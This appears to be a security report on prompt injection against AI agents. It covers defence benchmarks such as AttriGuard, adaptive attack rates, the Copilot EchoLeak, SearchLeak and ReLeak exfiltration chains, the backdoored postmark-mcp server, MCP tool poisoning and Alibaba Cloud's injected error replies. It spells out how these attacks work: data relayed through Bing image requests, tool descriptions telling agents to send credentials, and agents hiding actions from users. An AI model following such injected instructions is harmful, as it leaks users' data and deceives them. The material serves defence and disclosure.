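*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests each tool call before it runs, without changing the model. It repeats the agent's latest step with the same history, but rewrites the outside content to keep its facts and weaken any commands in it. If the agent still proposes essentially the same call, the user's request was probably the reason for it, and the call can go ahead. If the call disappears or changes substantially, AttriGuard treats it as the likely result of an injection. For instance, an agent summarising a page about composting has no reason to upload a file once the page no longer tells it to. Unlike NeuroTaint's similar test, AttriGuard's can block the connection before it is made.

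The comparison checks whether a call's purpose has changed, because a model seldom produces exactly the same output twice. The second run replays the original history because, if it started from the beginning, it might settle on a different but harmless plan, and the software would wrongly attribute the difference to the web page.

In tests with four models on two benchmarks, AttriGuard stopped every fixed attack, but made agents about 3% less useful and used roughly twice as many tokens. CaMeL, the full design behind the split between planner and reader, also stopped every fixed attack, but made agents about 20% less useful and used five times as many tokens. In a further test by He, Zhu and colleagues, the attacker knew exactly how AttriGuard worked and could try many times. With Google's Gemini 2.5 as the model, 6.6% of attacks succeeded. Other defences that had done well against fixed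 attacks failed 29.5% to 82.0% of the time against this kind of attacker.

AttriGuard examines only tool calls, so it would not catch data that leaves through an image link in the agent's answer. He, Zhu and colleagues also exclude tasks in which the user hands the decision to outside content. For example, if a user asks an agent to complete a to-do list that strangers can edit, a stranger can direct the agent by adding an item, without a prompt injection.

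### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

AttriGuard's rates of 0% and 6.6% came from different types of attack. In a fixed attack, the tester inserts a prewritten text once. In an adaptive attack, the attacker watches what the agent does, revises the text and tries again. *AutoPI* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the number of attempts alongside every success rate.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, starting with a fixed injection and then adapting it, with up to 64 attempts per task. The fixed injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks across the seven agents. With adaptation, the rate rose to 30.66% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65.23% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and between 78.81% and 95.41% for the other five. Neither Sonnet 5 nor GPT-5.5 is its maker's newest model.

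Both Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 also obeyed injected instructions more often when the attacker only wanted to influence the model's answer than when the attacker needed to change something in an application. The rates were 40.57% and 7.90% for Sonnet 5, and 81.43% and 28.52% for GPT-5.5. Sending an email or publishing a file would presumably count as changing something in an application, so the overall rates probably overstate the risk of those actions.

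A low success rate for an adaptive attacker may only mean that the attacker was weak. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), researchers tested Siren, which they describe as the only reproducible open-source adaptive attacker. It rarely succeeded, even against older models. Their own attacker, a group of agents that share notes as they search, found injections that worked on even the most robust models they tested.

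The scoring rule can change a result just as much. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of fixed attacks on models from several families, reports an average success rate of 19.6% when a language model judges the runs and 15.4% when a set of simple rules does. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) reports a much larger gap on identical recordings. The success rate was 21.7% when an attack counted as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted. Checking what the agent did with the tool reduced the rate to 1.2%. This matters for outbound connections because an agent that sends an ordinary email uses the same tool as one that sends a secret to a stranger. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents another adaptive method, from a study of 14 models, that isolates individual variables.

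### Rates that developers publish

Developers report injection rates for their own models, but their test conditions differ too much to rank the models. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI announced in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% for resisting indirect injection and 99.99% for resisting direct injection. The remaining 2.87% for indirect injection is hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts and the kind of attacker.

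In Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, the success rate of injection attacks varied with the number of attempts and the environment. *The Prompt Injection Problem*, by manveerc, quotes the card as reporting a rate of 8% for a single attempt when the agent operated a computer with all safeguards on. The rate rose to 50% with unlimited attempts, and was 0% in coding environments.

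Even a shared test can favour one developer's models. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded agent sessions and used an automated attacker to write an injection for each. The report advises caution in comparing models because the attacker had trained against Claude models. It also warns that a model may behave unexpectedly when it continues a session that a different model began.

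### What repeated attempts add up to

Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. A single attempt fails with probability 0.99, and 100 attempts all fail with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

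or about 63%. After 300 attempts it is about 95%. Large numbers of attempts are realistic. In a three-week competition that Gray Swan ran, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Only about 3% worked, but that still came to 8,648 successful attacks, and in each of them the agent also hid the harmful action from the user.

Real attempts are rarely independent, though. The table below gives the same formula's results for four agents in *BrowseSafe++*, assuming that each of 64 attempts has a chance of success equal to the agent's fixed-attack rate.

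| Agent | Fixed attacks | Formula, 64 attempts | Measured, up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% |

The formula's estimate is far too high for Sonnet 5 and too low for the other three models. The estimate is too low when the attacker learns from failures, because later attempts are then more likely to succeed than the first.

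The formula for independent attempts overestimates an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once when the average success rate combines attacks that always work with attacks that never do. In *The Framing Gap*, the five versions of the strongest page had an average success rate of 52%. The published figures are consistent with two versions that always worked, one that worked 60% of the time and two that never worked. An attacker who chose one of these versions at random and sent it ten times would succeed at least once about 60% of the time, whereas the formula predicts 99.9%. Sonnet 4.6 seems to have had a similar ceiling. At 8% per attempt, independent attempts would pass 50% on the ninth try and continue towards 100%, but in Anthropic's test even unlimited attempts reached only 50%.

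An agent that ignores an injection has still read it, so defenders can log and investigate the failed attempt. They may then be able to block the source before a later attempt succeeds.

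## Microsoft 365 Copilot: EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. It answers questions about a company's documents, mail and chats, and it can read anything the employee using it can read, including email from strangers. That gives it two parts of Willison's lethal trifecta by design. Microsoft has tried to block the third, a way to send data out, but researchers keep finding one. The security company Aim Security disclosed an attack called EchoLeak in June 2025, and Varonis, a data security company, disclosed SearchLeak in June 2026. Cato Networks, a network security company that had since bought Aim Security, disclosed three more attacks under the name ReLeak on 3 December 2026. Microsoft has fixed the flaws behind all five, and nobody has reported a real attack that used them.

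### How an unread email gets into the context

If an employee asks Copilot how much parental leave the company offers, Copilot first has to search for the policy, because the model doesn't know it. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains that Copilot queries Microsoft Graph, the service that gives programs access to a customer's Microsoft 365 data. The results can come from the employee's mailbox, OneDrive and SharePoint files, and Teams chats. Copilot adds them to the context, and the model writes its answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

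Copilot searches for text related to the employee's question, including in emails the employee hasn't opened. If the employee asks about parental leave and a stranger has sent an email that appears to be about it, Copilot may retrieve that email along with the real policy, and the model then reads any instructions it contains. Advice about not opening suspicious mail doesn't help, because Copilot reads the email on the employee's behalf.

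The attack is called "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to click on anything, but the attacker can't choose when it will work or be sure that it will. The email has to resemble something the employee later asks about, and Ravia admits that Copilot is fairly unlikely to retrieve an email if the attacker simply guesses the question. His team wrote a test email that Copilot retrieved for questions on various topics, but he gives no figure for how often.

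### EchoLeak: an image request relayed by Teams

Ravia's team, Aim Labs, found EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The public CVE catalogue lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711. Anyone could send the email, and the attack could take whatever was in Copilot's context: the chat so far, anything retrieved from Microsoft Graph, and preloaded details such as the user's and organisation's names.

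Microsoft had several safeguards, including a classifier that was supposed to block injections, which Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection attacks, before they reached the model. The classifier did not recognise the test email as one. Ravia blames a shortage of good training examples, since an injection can be about almost any subject and in any tone or language.

Copilot also removed links to outside websites from its answers, but this filter missed some links and images. The user would have had to click a link, whereas the browser would load an image automatically.

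The browser also enforced a content security policy, which is a web page's list of the hosts from which the browser may load images or other material. Copilot's list did not include the attacker's server, so the browser would have refused to contact it directly. But the list included many Microsoft services, and one of them, part of Teams, would fetch an outside address when asked. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server. An earlier version of the attack used SharePoint and worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but the Teams version required no action from the victim.

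Copilot normally shows which sources it used for an answer. This could have alerted a careful user, but the researchers kept the malicious email out of the references.

Ravia calls the underlying problem an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text leads the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. It is an instance of Hardy's confused deputy problem. Ravia thinks an email from outside the organisation should not be able to make the model use data from inside it, and the labels in FIDES are one way to enforce such a rule. Willison (2025) was less inclined to see EchoLeak as a new kind of attack, and called it an extended variant of data thefts already seen in a dozen products.

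Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before Aim Labs published the details in June. Ravia does not describe the fix, but he reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* also reports Microsoft's assurance that no attacker had obtained user data. As far as Ravia's team knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, although the Windows Central headline could suggest that a better configuration would have helped.

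### SearchLeak: one click on a genuine Microsoft link

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) showed that an attacker could give Copilot instructions through a link. Copilot's enterprise search page can take its question from the web address that opens it, as many search engines do. Copilot treated this text as instructions to carry out as well as words to search for. When a victim clicked the link, a genuine Microsoft page opened and Copilot started work without the victim typing anything.

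Varonis had used the same method against Copilot Personal, the consumer version, and its researchers were surprised that it still worked on the business product. An attacker could send the link by email, Teams or any other messaging app. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that link filters were unlikely to flag it because it led to a real Microsoft domain.

An attack that needs a click is less likely to succeed, because the victim may ignore the message. But the attacker doesn't have to wait for Copilot to retrieve an email, and can tell Copilot what to look for. SearchLeak could expose everything the user had access to, including "emails, documents, meeting data", Dor Yardeni of Varonis told eSecurity Planet (*SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*). In the demonstration, Copilot sent out only an email's subject line. That can be enough to take over an account,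 because some services put one-time security codes there.

The attacker's text also arrived in the place meant for the user's own request, so a safeguard that looks for instructions in retrieved documents might never examine it. A system that tracks provenance would trust the text as the user's unless it recorded that the question came from a link.

The data again left through an image request. Copilot was supposed to make any web code in its answers harmless by turning it into plain text, but it did this only once the answer was complete. By then the browser, which displayed the answer as it arrived, had already requested the image. The content security policy didn't block the request because it allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing has a feature that fetches an image from an address supplied by the user, and this feature delivered the data to the attacker's server.

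Microsoft assigned SearchLeak the identifier CVE-2026-42824 and rated it critical, its highest severity rating, but the numerical scores were lower. On the standard 0-to-10 scale, Microsoft gave it 6.5 and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) attributes the difference to the victim's click, which Microsoft counted as a mitigating factor, while the database assessed the flaw as needing no user action. Microsoft's assessment is more accurate, because nothing happened until the victim clicked.

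Microsoft again made the fix on its own servers, in early June 2026, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool*. Varonis doesn't specify what Microsoft changed. It does explain that the attack needed the instructions in the link, the late clean-up of the answer and the relay through Bing, so Microsoft could have stopped SearchLeak by fixing any one of them. Two months later Varonis disclosed another Copilot flaw, CoSnitch, which Microsoft also fixed on its servers, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*.

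### ReLeak: images, saved files and a code sandbox

The EchoLeak team, now called Cato AI Labs, returned to Copilot in the summer of 2026, one year after EchoLeak. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents the results as three zero-click attacks. Each began like EchoLeak, with an email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question. Copilot could use any private data the user had permission to see. The attacks differed in how they sent the data out.

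One used an image in Copilot's answer. The user's browser requested the image from Bing, and Bing passed the data on to the attacker's server. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, compares this to SearchLeak, which used a similar channel but needed a click. Cato AI Labs reported its findings between 29 July and 20 August, less than three months after Microsoft fixed SearchLeak. The June fix may have repaired a different part of the SearchLeak attack and left Bing able to relay data, or Cato's researchers may have found another Bing feature that could relay it.

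Another attack used Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Copilot created a file with confidential data in a link's address and saved it to OneDrive or SharePoint. Microsoft's servers then processed the file in the background and followed the link, so the user did not have to open the file. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) reports that the requests in Cato's tests arrived one to eight minutes after the chat had ended.

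The remaining attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small Python programs, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet. The programs run in a sandbox, and Microsoft promises in its documentation that no network traffic can enter or leave it. But Cato's researchers found that code running in the sandbox could send confidential data to an outside server without going through a browser or Bing. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and raised its score from 7.4 to 8.6. Antipov adds that agents built with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can also use the code interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

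The allowlist in the eBay experiment was certain to work only if its code had no bugs. The same is true of Microsoft's sandbox, which is much more complicated than a comparison of host names. An organisation that relies on such a block should test it from the inside and also monitor the network outside it.

Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, gives the date of each fix:

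| Way out | Flaw | Microsoft's fix (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Code interpreter | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September |
| Saved files | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November |
| Image through Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November |

Microsoft fixed the code interpreter four to seven weeks after receiving the report, depending on when in the reporting period it arrived. The other two fixes took about 12 to 16 weeks. This order makes sense because the code interpreter gave the most direct route out, but it left the flaw most like SearchLeak open the longest.

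Cato AI Labs researchers found the flaws by directing AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust their next attempts. This is an adaptive attack like those in *BrowseSafe++*, but against a commercial product with all its safeguards in place. The news accounts don't include the number of attempts the agents needed, so it is hard to tell how difficult the work would have been for a criminal.

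### What a customer could see

In all five attacks, a Microsoft program running on Microsoft's infrastructure contacted the attacker's server. The last column below is inferred from how each attack worked, because none of the researchers published a customer's logs.

| Attack | How the text got in | What contacted the attacker's server | What the customer's network could record |
|---|---|---|---|
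| EchoLeak | Email | Teams, after a request from the browser | A browser request to Teams |
| SearchLeak | Link | Bing, after a request from the browser | The opening of a Copilot link, then a browser request to Bing |
| ReLeak, image | Email | Bing, after a request from the browser | A browser request to Bing |
| ReLeak, saved file | Email | Microsoft's file processing | Only ordinary traffic with Copilot |
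| ReLeak, code | Email | Copilot's code sandbox | Only ordinary traffic with Copilot |

The customer's firewall records a request relayed through Bing as an ordinary connection from an employee's browser to a well-known Microsoft host, from which Copilot's page is allowed to load images. Bing then connects to the attacker from Microsoft's network. Because the customer's machines never look up the attacker's domain or connect to it, a blocklist of known malicious hosts does not stop the request, and an allowlist that includes Bing lets it through.

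The evidence is in the rest of the web address, which contains the attacker's address and the stolen data. Web traffic is encrypted, so a firewall can normally read only the host. To record the full address, a customer would have had to decrypt employees' traffic at a proxy or collect the address from the browser. After SearchLeak, ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* advised administrators to look for abnormal connections to Bing's image services. This advice is hard to follow without the full addresses, because administrators can then see only the number and timing of requests to a site that employees use every day.

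SearchLeak left the most evidence for customers to find. Someone had to send the link, so it might still be in a mailbox or a Teams chat. The instructions were part of the link, so Varonis recommends searching for Copilot search links with unusually long or encoded questions, or questions that contain web code. The victim might also have noticed Copilot searching their mail unasked, or an odd answer, but by then the data had already leaked. Varonis also tells users to inspect links before clicking, but this offers little protection because the link really does lead to Microsoft.

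The email attacks left less evidence. The email would still be in the mailbox unless someone deleted it, but an investigator would need a reason to look for it. In the attack with saved files, the document containing the link should also have remained in OneDrive or SharePoint, and it might be the customer's best evidence. According to the published accounts, the code interpreter left no such file, and records of the connection would be in Microsoft's systems.

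Customers could do little to prevent these attacks short of switching Copilot off, because they don't control the content security policy on Copilot's pages, the order in which Copilot cleans up its answers or the network settings of its sandbox. Varonis's advice to review content security policies for hosts that fetch outside addresses is useful mainly to companies that build their own assistants. Customers could limit the damage by removing permissions that employees didn't need, as ThaiCERT suggests, because Copilot cannot retrieve a file that its user has no right to open. This doesn't protect the files and mail that employees do need.

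Because Microsoft made the fixes on its own servers, they reached every customer at once. Pixel Magazine reports that ReLeak is solved for those who keep Microsoft 365 up to date, but Faisal says customers don't need to install or do anything. However, customers could not speed up the fixes or protect themselves in the meantime. They heard about ReLeak in December, at least three months after Microsoft did, and the full public records for the image and saved-file flaws had still not appeared by then.

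Customers also have difficulty checking whether an attack happened before the fix. Cato AI Labs stated on 3 December that it knew of no affected customers and no exploitation of ReLeak in real attacks. This is only partly reassuring because Cato's researchers, unlike Microsoft, can't inspect the logs of Bing, OneDrive or the code sandbox. For EchoLeak, Microsoft itself confirmed that no customers were affected. Faisal's article opens by attributing a similar statement about ReLeak to Microsoft, but later attributes it to Cato.

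### Has Microsoft made progress?

Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. According to Faisal, their explanation was that Copilot still could not reliably distinguish untrusted content from legitimate instructions. Microsoft's injection defences stopped none of the three ReLeak attacks.

Microsoft had described those defences in July 2025, soon after EchoLeak became public, in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*. Hardened system prompts and spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, make the model less likely to follow an injection. A classifier called Prompt Shields is designed to detect injections. If an injection gets past these defences, Microsoft limits the harm with access controls on data, requests for the user's approval, and ordinary code that blocks known ways of sending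 data out. Microsoft accepts that some injections will succeed and aims to design its products so that customers are still safe when they do.

By that standard, the layers that limit harm should have kept the data inside even if the injection succeeded, but in each of these attacks they did not. EchoLeak got past the link filter and the content security policy. SearchLeak got past the content security policy and the clean-up of the answer. ReLeak got data out through Bing, through background file processing and through a sandbox that was supposed to have no network access. Copilot never requested user approval during the ReLeak attacks.

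In Microsoft's defence, safeguards in ordinary code can be repaired, and once Microsoft closes a route, rewording the email will not reopen it. The layers also forced the researchers to combine several flaws, and SearchLeak would have failed if any one safeguard had worked. Cato also has a commercial interest, since it sells protection for AI systems, and Ravia's account of EchoLeak ends by recommending his company's own product. That is a reason to treat the verdict with caution, but not to doubt the flaws, which Microsoft acknowledged and fixed.

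The complaint still seems largely fair. Over a year after EchoLeak, the same team could again start an attack with an email that Copilot retrieved and obeyed. Microsoft has mostly responded by blocking the routes through which data can leave, while new features have added more of them. Copilot can now create files and run code, and ReLeak used both abilities to extract data. A list of known routes has to grow with every such feature, and outside researchers found these gaps before Microsoft closed them.

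Ravia's rule, that outside email should not be able to draw on inside data, would deal with the cause more directly. If Copilot tracked where its text came from, it could refuse to load an outside image, follow a link or run networked code whenever a stranger's email was in the context. A strict version of the rule would restrict Copilot whenever it retrieved outside email, which would make it much less useful because many questions about work involve email from customers, suppliers or job applicants. Microsoft could limit this problem by restricting only the actions that can send data out, while still letting Copilot read and summarise the mail. Every feature that can open a connection would then have to obey the rule, including any that work on a file after the chat has ended.

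## The postmark-mcp package: a tool that copied emails to its author

The Copilot attacks worked only because the model followed instructions in a stranger's text, but in September 2025 a tool called postmark-mcp leaked email without any such text. It was an MCP server that let agents send email through Postmark, a service companies use for automatic messages such as password resets and receipts. One line of its code sent a hidden copy of every message to the package's publisher. Koi, the security company that found it, called it the first malicious MCP server seen in real use.

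### Two harmless days, then version 1.0.16

ActiveCampaign, which owns Postmark, put a genuine server called postmark-mcp on GitHub in June 2025. The company labelled it experimental, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. ActiveCampaign did not publish it on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, so the name was still available there. On 15 September, a developer with no connection to the company uploaded a copy of the code to npm under the same name, according to The Hacker News (2025).

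Koi found nothing wrong with the versions up to 1.0.15. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, had one extra line of code that added the publisher's address to each email as a blind copy (Bcc) recipient, hidden from the other recipients. The publisher used both a look-alike name and a backdoored update, which *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists as separate threats.

The publisher released all the harmless versions within about two days, and the copying had gone on for eight days when Koi published its report on 25 September. These dates don't fit very well with Koi's account, which describes trust slowly earned and then betrayed, and warns that such a tool can be legitimate "for months". Users probably trusted the name more than the package's record, which was too short to show whether it could be trusted.

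Koi's scanner flagged version 1.0.16 because the package's behaviour had changed. Koi contacted the publisher, who did not reply but deleted the package from npm. This stopped new downloads from npm but did not remove the copies already on users' machines. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* warned that these installed servers would go on copying mail. They also still sent mail normally, so users had little reason to notice that the package had been deleted. Each user had to uninstall their own copy. Koi and Postmark also advised users to check their mail logs and replace any passwords or keys in the stolen emails.

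### A correct tool call and an extra recipient

Suppose an employee asks an agent to email an invoice to a customer. The model calls the sending tool with the customer's address, a subject and the text. The server's code builds the message, adds the hidden recipient and passes it to Postmark. Postmark sends it, the tool returns a success message, and the agent tells the employee that the invoice was sent.

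The model did its job correctly. The agent never received the new line, although The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* reported that the line "told agents" to add the copy. Asking the employee for approval would not have helped, because the request would have shown the right recipient.

Postmark probably carried the copied emails to the package's publisher. The package copied emails by adding a Bcc recipient to the message, so it did not need a second connection, and its description, preserved in ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp*, said it used Postmark's official software kit. PowerDMARC, an email security company, also concludes that the copies travelled through the victims' legitimate mail systems, and adds that they passed the standard checks for forged senders. Koi wrote that the emails went to "the developer's personal server", which could suggest that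 victims' machines connected to that server directly. Nobody has published a recording of the network traffic to confirm the route.

The copies went out through Postmark, so a monitor of destination hosts would have recorded only the usual traffic to Postmark, and an allowlist that included Postmark would not have blocked them. If the tool had contacted its author directly, telemetry from the machine running the server would have shown an extra connection.

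Postmark customers could have found the copied emails by searching their mail logs for the publisher's address. According to Postmark's *Messages API*, the service records the Bcc recipients of each sent message and lets customers search by recipient. Monitoring the number of messages would not have exposed the copying, because Postmark counts an email with several recipients as one message.

Postmark keeps these records for 45 days by default, so the earliest evidence expired around 1 November 2025. A customer who chose the seven-day minimum would have lost the first day's records on 24 September, the day before Koi's report.

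### The estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day

Koi estimated the damage by multiplying three numbers:

$$1{,}500 \text{ weekly downloads} \times 20\% = 300 \text{ organisations}$$

$$300 \times (10 \text{ to } 50 \text{ emails a day}) = 3{,}000 \text{ to } 15{,}000 \text{ emails a day}$$

Koi called this a "guestimate" and gave no data for either the 20% or the 10 to 50 emails. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* changed the estimate when repeating it, describing the 300 organisations as 20% of 15,000 users, which would be 3,000.

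The download count used in the calculation also has problems. The Hacker News reported that the package had 1,643 downloads in total. It had been on npm for only about ten days, so "1,500 a week" accounts for almost all of its downloads and isn't a steady weekly rate. Some of those downloads must also have been of the harmless versions.

A download also doesn't necessarily represent a user. In 2014, *numeric precision matters*, npm's explanation of its download statistics, warned that the counts include build servers, mirrors and robots that download every package for analysis. Dozens of servers copied each new package as soon as it appeared. The publisher of postmark-mcp released versions up to at least 1.0.18, so each version averaged roughly 90 downloads. Automated copying could account for most of them.

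Dave Ferguson of ReversingLabs, a software security company, thought the attack "may have been just a test" because the genuine project on GitHub had only two stars. This is weaker evidence, because people could have found the package on npm without looking at GitHub. But together, these facts suggest that far fewer than 300 organisations were using the malicious version, perhaps only a handful. None of the accounts names a victim.

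Postmark was in the best position to count the stolen emails, because it delivered them all and they all went to the same recipient. Its public statement gives no number. Even a few stolen emails could have done serious harm if they included password resets.

### Tool poisoning, which works through the model

Five months earlier, researchers had shown another way for a malicious MCP server to redirect email. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), published on 1 April, named this technique tool poisoning. The server hides instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads in full. Users can miss them because they usually see only a short version.

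The researchers tested this on Cursor, a coding agent. They gave it a tool described as adding numbers. The description also included instructions to read private files and pass their contents to the tool as an extra value. Cursor sent the tool the user's login keys and a configuration file that typically holds credentials. It asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window didn't show all the data being sent.

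In their other experiment, Cursor had a legitimate email tool from one server and the malicious number-adding tool from another. The malicious tool's description included an instruction to send all emails to the attacker's address. Cursor did so, even when the user had named a different recipient. It didn't have to call the malicious tool for the attack to work, because having the description in its context was enough. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing.

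Both this attack and postmark-mcp sent email to a stranger, but they left different evidence:

| Evidence | Invariant Labs' email experiment | postmark-mcp |
|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | Hidden instructions in the number-adding tool | Nothing unusual |
| Agent's tool call | Wrong recipient | Right recipient |
| Sent email | Wrong recipient | Right recipient and a hidden one |

An investigator can narrow down where the fault arose by comparing the tool call with the sent email. If both have the same wrong recipient, something misled the model. If they differ, the fault is in the tool or somewhere after it.

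Tool poisoning still works on many agents. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) reports tests of 18 models in 12 frameworks, the software used to build agents, with 45 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of tests. In about two-thirds of those successes, the agent called the attacker's tool, but the researchers did not confirm any contact with the attacker's server. They confirmed contact in about 8% of all tests, including just under 3% in which a secret reached the server. They found no deliberate defence against tool poisoning in any of the frameworks.

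Model choice seems to matter more than framework choice. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) summarises earlier work that found significant differences between models but not between frameworks, and another study in which more capable models were often easier to exploit. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested tools offered by web pages and found that newer models did somewhat better. When the attack depended on the wording of a tool's description, the average success rate was 13 to 18 percentage points lower with newer models in three conditions and the same in two. In one of those conditions, the attack never worked on Claude Opus but worked 72% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attacks on the way web pages register tools succeeded almost every time, whatever the model.

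In August 2026 a malicious server that used tool poisoning appeared outside the laboratory. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes the server, which offered to format and summarise text. After a client had made three tool calls, the server replaced its tool descriptions with instructions to look for passwords and keys and to hide this from the user, so a short test before approval would have found nothing wrong. One GitHub account sent 23 pull requests within 74 minutes, most of them proposing to add the server to other people's projects. No project had accepted any of them when Fogel's team checked, so the campaign may have had no victims.

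Other malicious servers from 2026 resembled postmark-mcp more closely. OSV's *MAL-2026-4774* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, describes a Python package that advertised one harmless tool but also offered agents two undocumented ones. Another package took a name close to that of an official MCP database server. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), it sent out the machine's host name during installation, before any agent had used it.

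### What supply-chain checks would have caught

The simplest effective safeguard was to check who had published the package. Postmark had published no MCP server on npm at the time, so a company that accepted servers only from the service's own provider would have rejected postmark-mcp from its first version. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) also points out that using the genuine GitHub version would have avoided the attack.

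A digital signature would not have been enough without that check. It can show which account published a package and that nobody has altered it since. But the publisher of postmark-mcp could have validly signed the malicious version, so the user still has to know whose signature to expect. Postmark now makes this easier by publishing its server on npm under ActiveCampaign's name prefix.

Genuine publishers can also lose control of their packages. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) records that in November 2025 attackers put malicious code into three versions of the official MCP server of Postman, a company unrelated to Postmark. Checking the publisher would not have caught those versions.

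Reviewing changes would have caught version 1.0.16, because the new line put an undisguised, fixed outside address into the function that sends mail. A scanner looking only for typical malware might have missed it, since adding a Bcc recipient is a normal feature of email software. Koi's scanner flagged the change, though Koi sells this kind of monitoring. Its public warning came eight days after the release, so customers who relied on public warnings were exposed for all of that time.

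Invariant Labs recommends storing a fingerprint of each tool's description and checking it before use. This check would have missed postmark-mcp because the only reported change was in its code. It would have caught the server Fogel describes if the client repeated the check whenever the descriptions changed. Fogel adds that the user should have to approve the tool again before the new description can influence anything sensitive.

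Pinning means fixing the version of a package so that it cannot update automatically. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes running the latest version as common practice, and users who did this began leaking email without doing anything. Anyone who had pinned version 1.0.15 would have been safe. But the package was harmless for only two days, and anyone who first installed it after that could have pinned a malicious version. A rule against installing any version less than two weeks old would have protected those users too, but it would also delay urgent fixes.

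A customer can't pin the code of a server that its supplier hosts. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the public MCP registry, which listed 21,643 servers in August 2026. Among servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, and 40.6% had done so silently. The paper also found a change that directly affects outbound connections, with 4.2% having moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same identity in the registry. The protocol does not alert clients to such a move. Most of these changes were probably ordinary, harmless development, so a company could start by reviewing changes of host.

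An inventory of MCP servers would have shortened the theft, though not prevented it. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) listed the malicious versions on 26 September, the day after Koi's report. A company with a list of its installed servers and their versions could have found the affected machines that day. Koi complains that MCP servers are usually missing from such lists because developers install them on their own.

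Narrow permissions would have helped least here, because the tool abused the permission to send email, which it needed to do its job. They would have limited what else the publisher could do. The package ran with its user's full rights on the machine, so another update could also have read files. It also held the customer's Postmark token, the key that lets a program use the account. Postmark's documentation shows that the same kind of token can retrieve the text of past messages. Koi reported no sign that the publisher used the token this way, but replacing it would still be a sensible precaution. Using a separate token for the agent's mail would keep the tool from reading the company's other messages.

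## Alibaba Cloud's command-line tool: instructions in a genuine service's reply

In December 2026 a genuine cloud provider, rather than an imitator like the publisher of postmark-mcp, turned out to be sending instructions to its customers' agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the Chinese company's official command-line tool, a program for managing cloud services with typed commands, had returned error messages containing instructions for AI agents to provide details of the user's computer and of themselves. Alibaba Cloud called the messages a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop. Nobody has reported an agent that complied.

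### What the reply asked for

A developer who posts as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX found the messages while an agent was querying his cloud resources. After about an hour of normal use, queries about virtual machines, databases, billing and identities began to fail, although one way of accessing stored files still worked. Some of the failed queries returned 7,153 bytes of English text in a structured data format, with instructions for the agent to collect certain details and send them to a given address.

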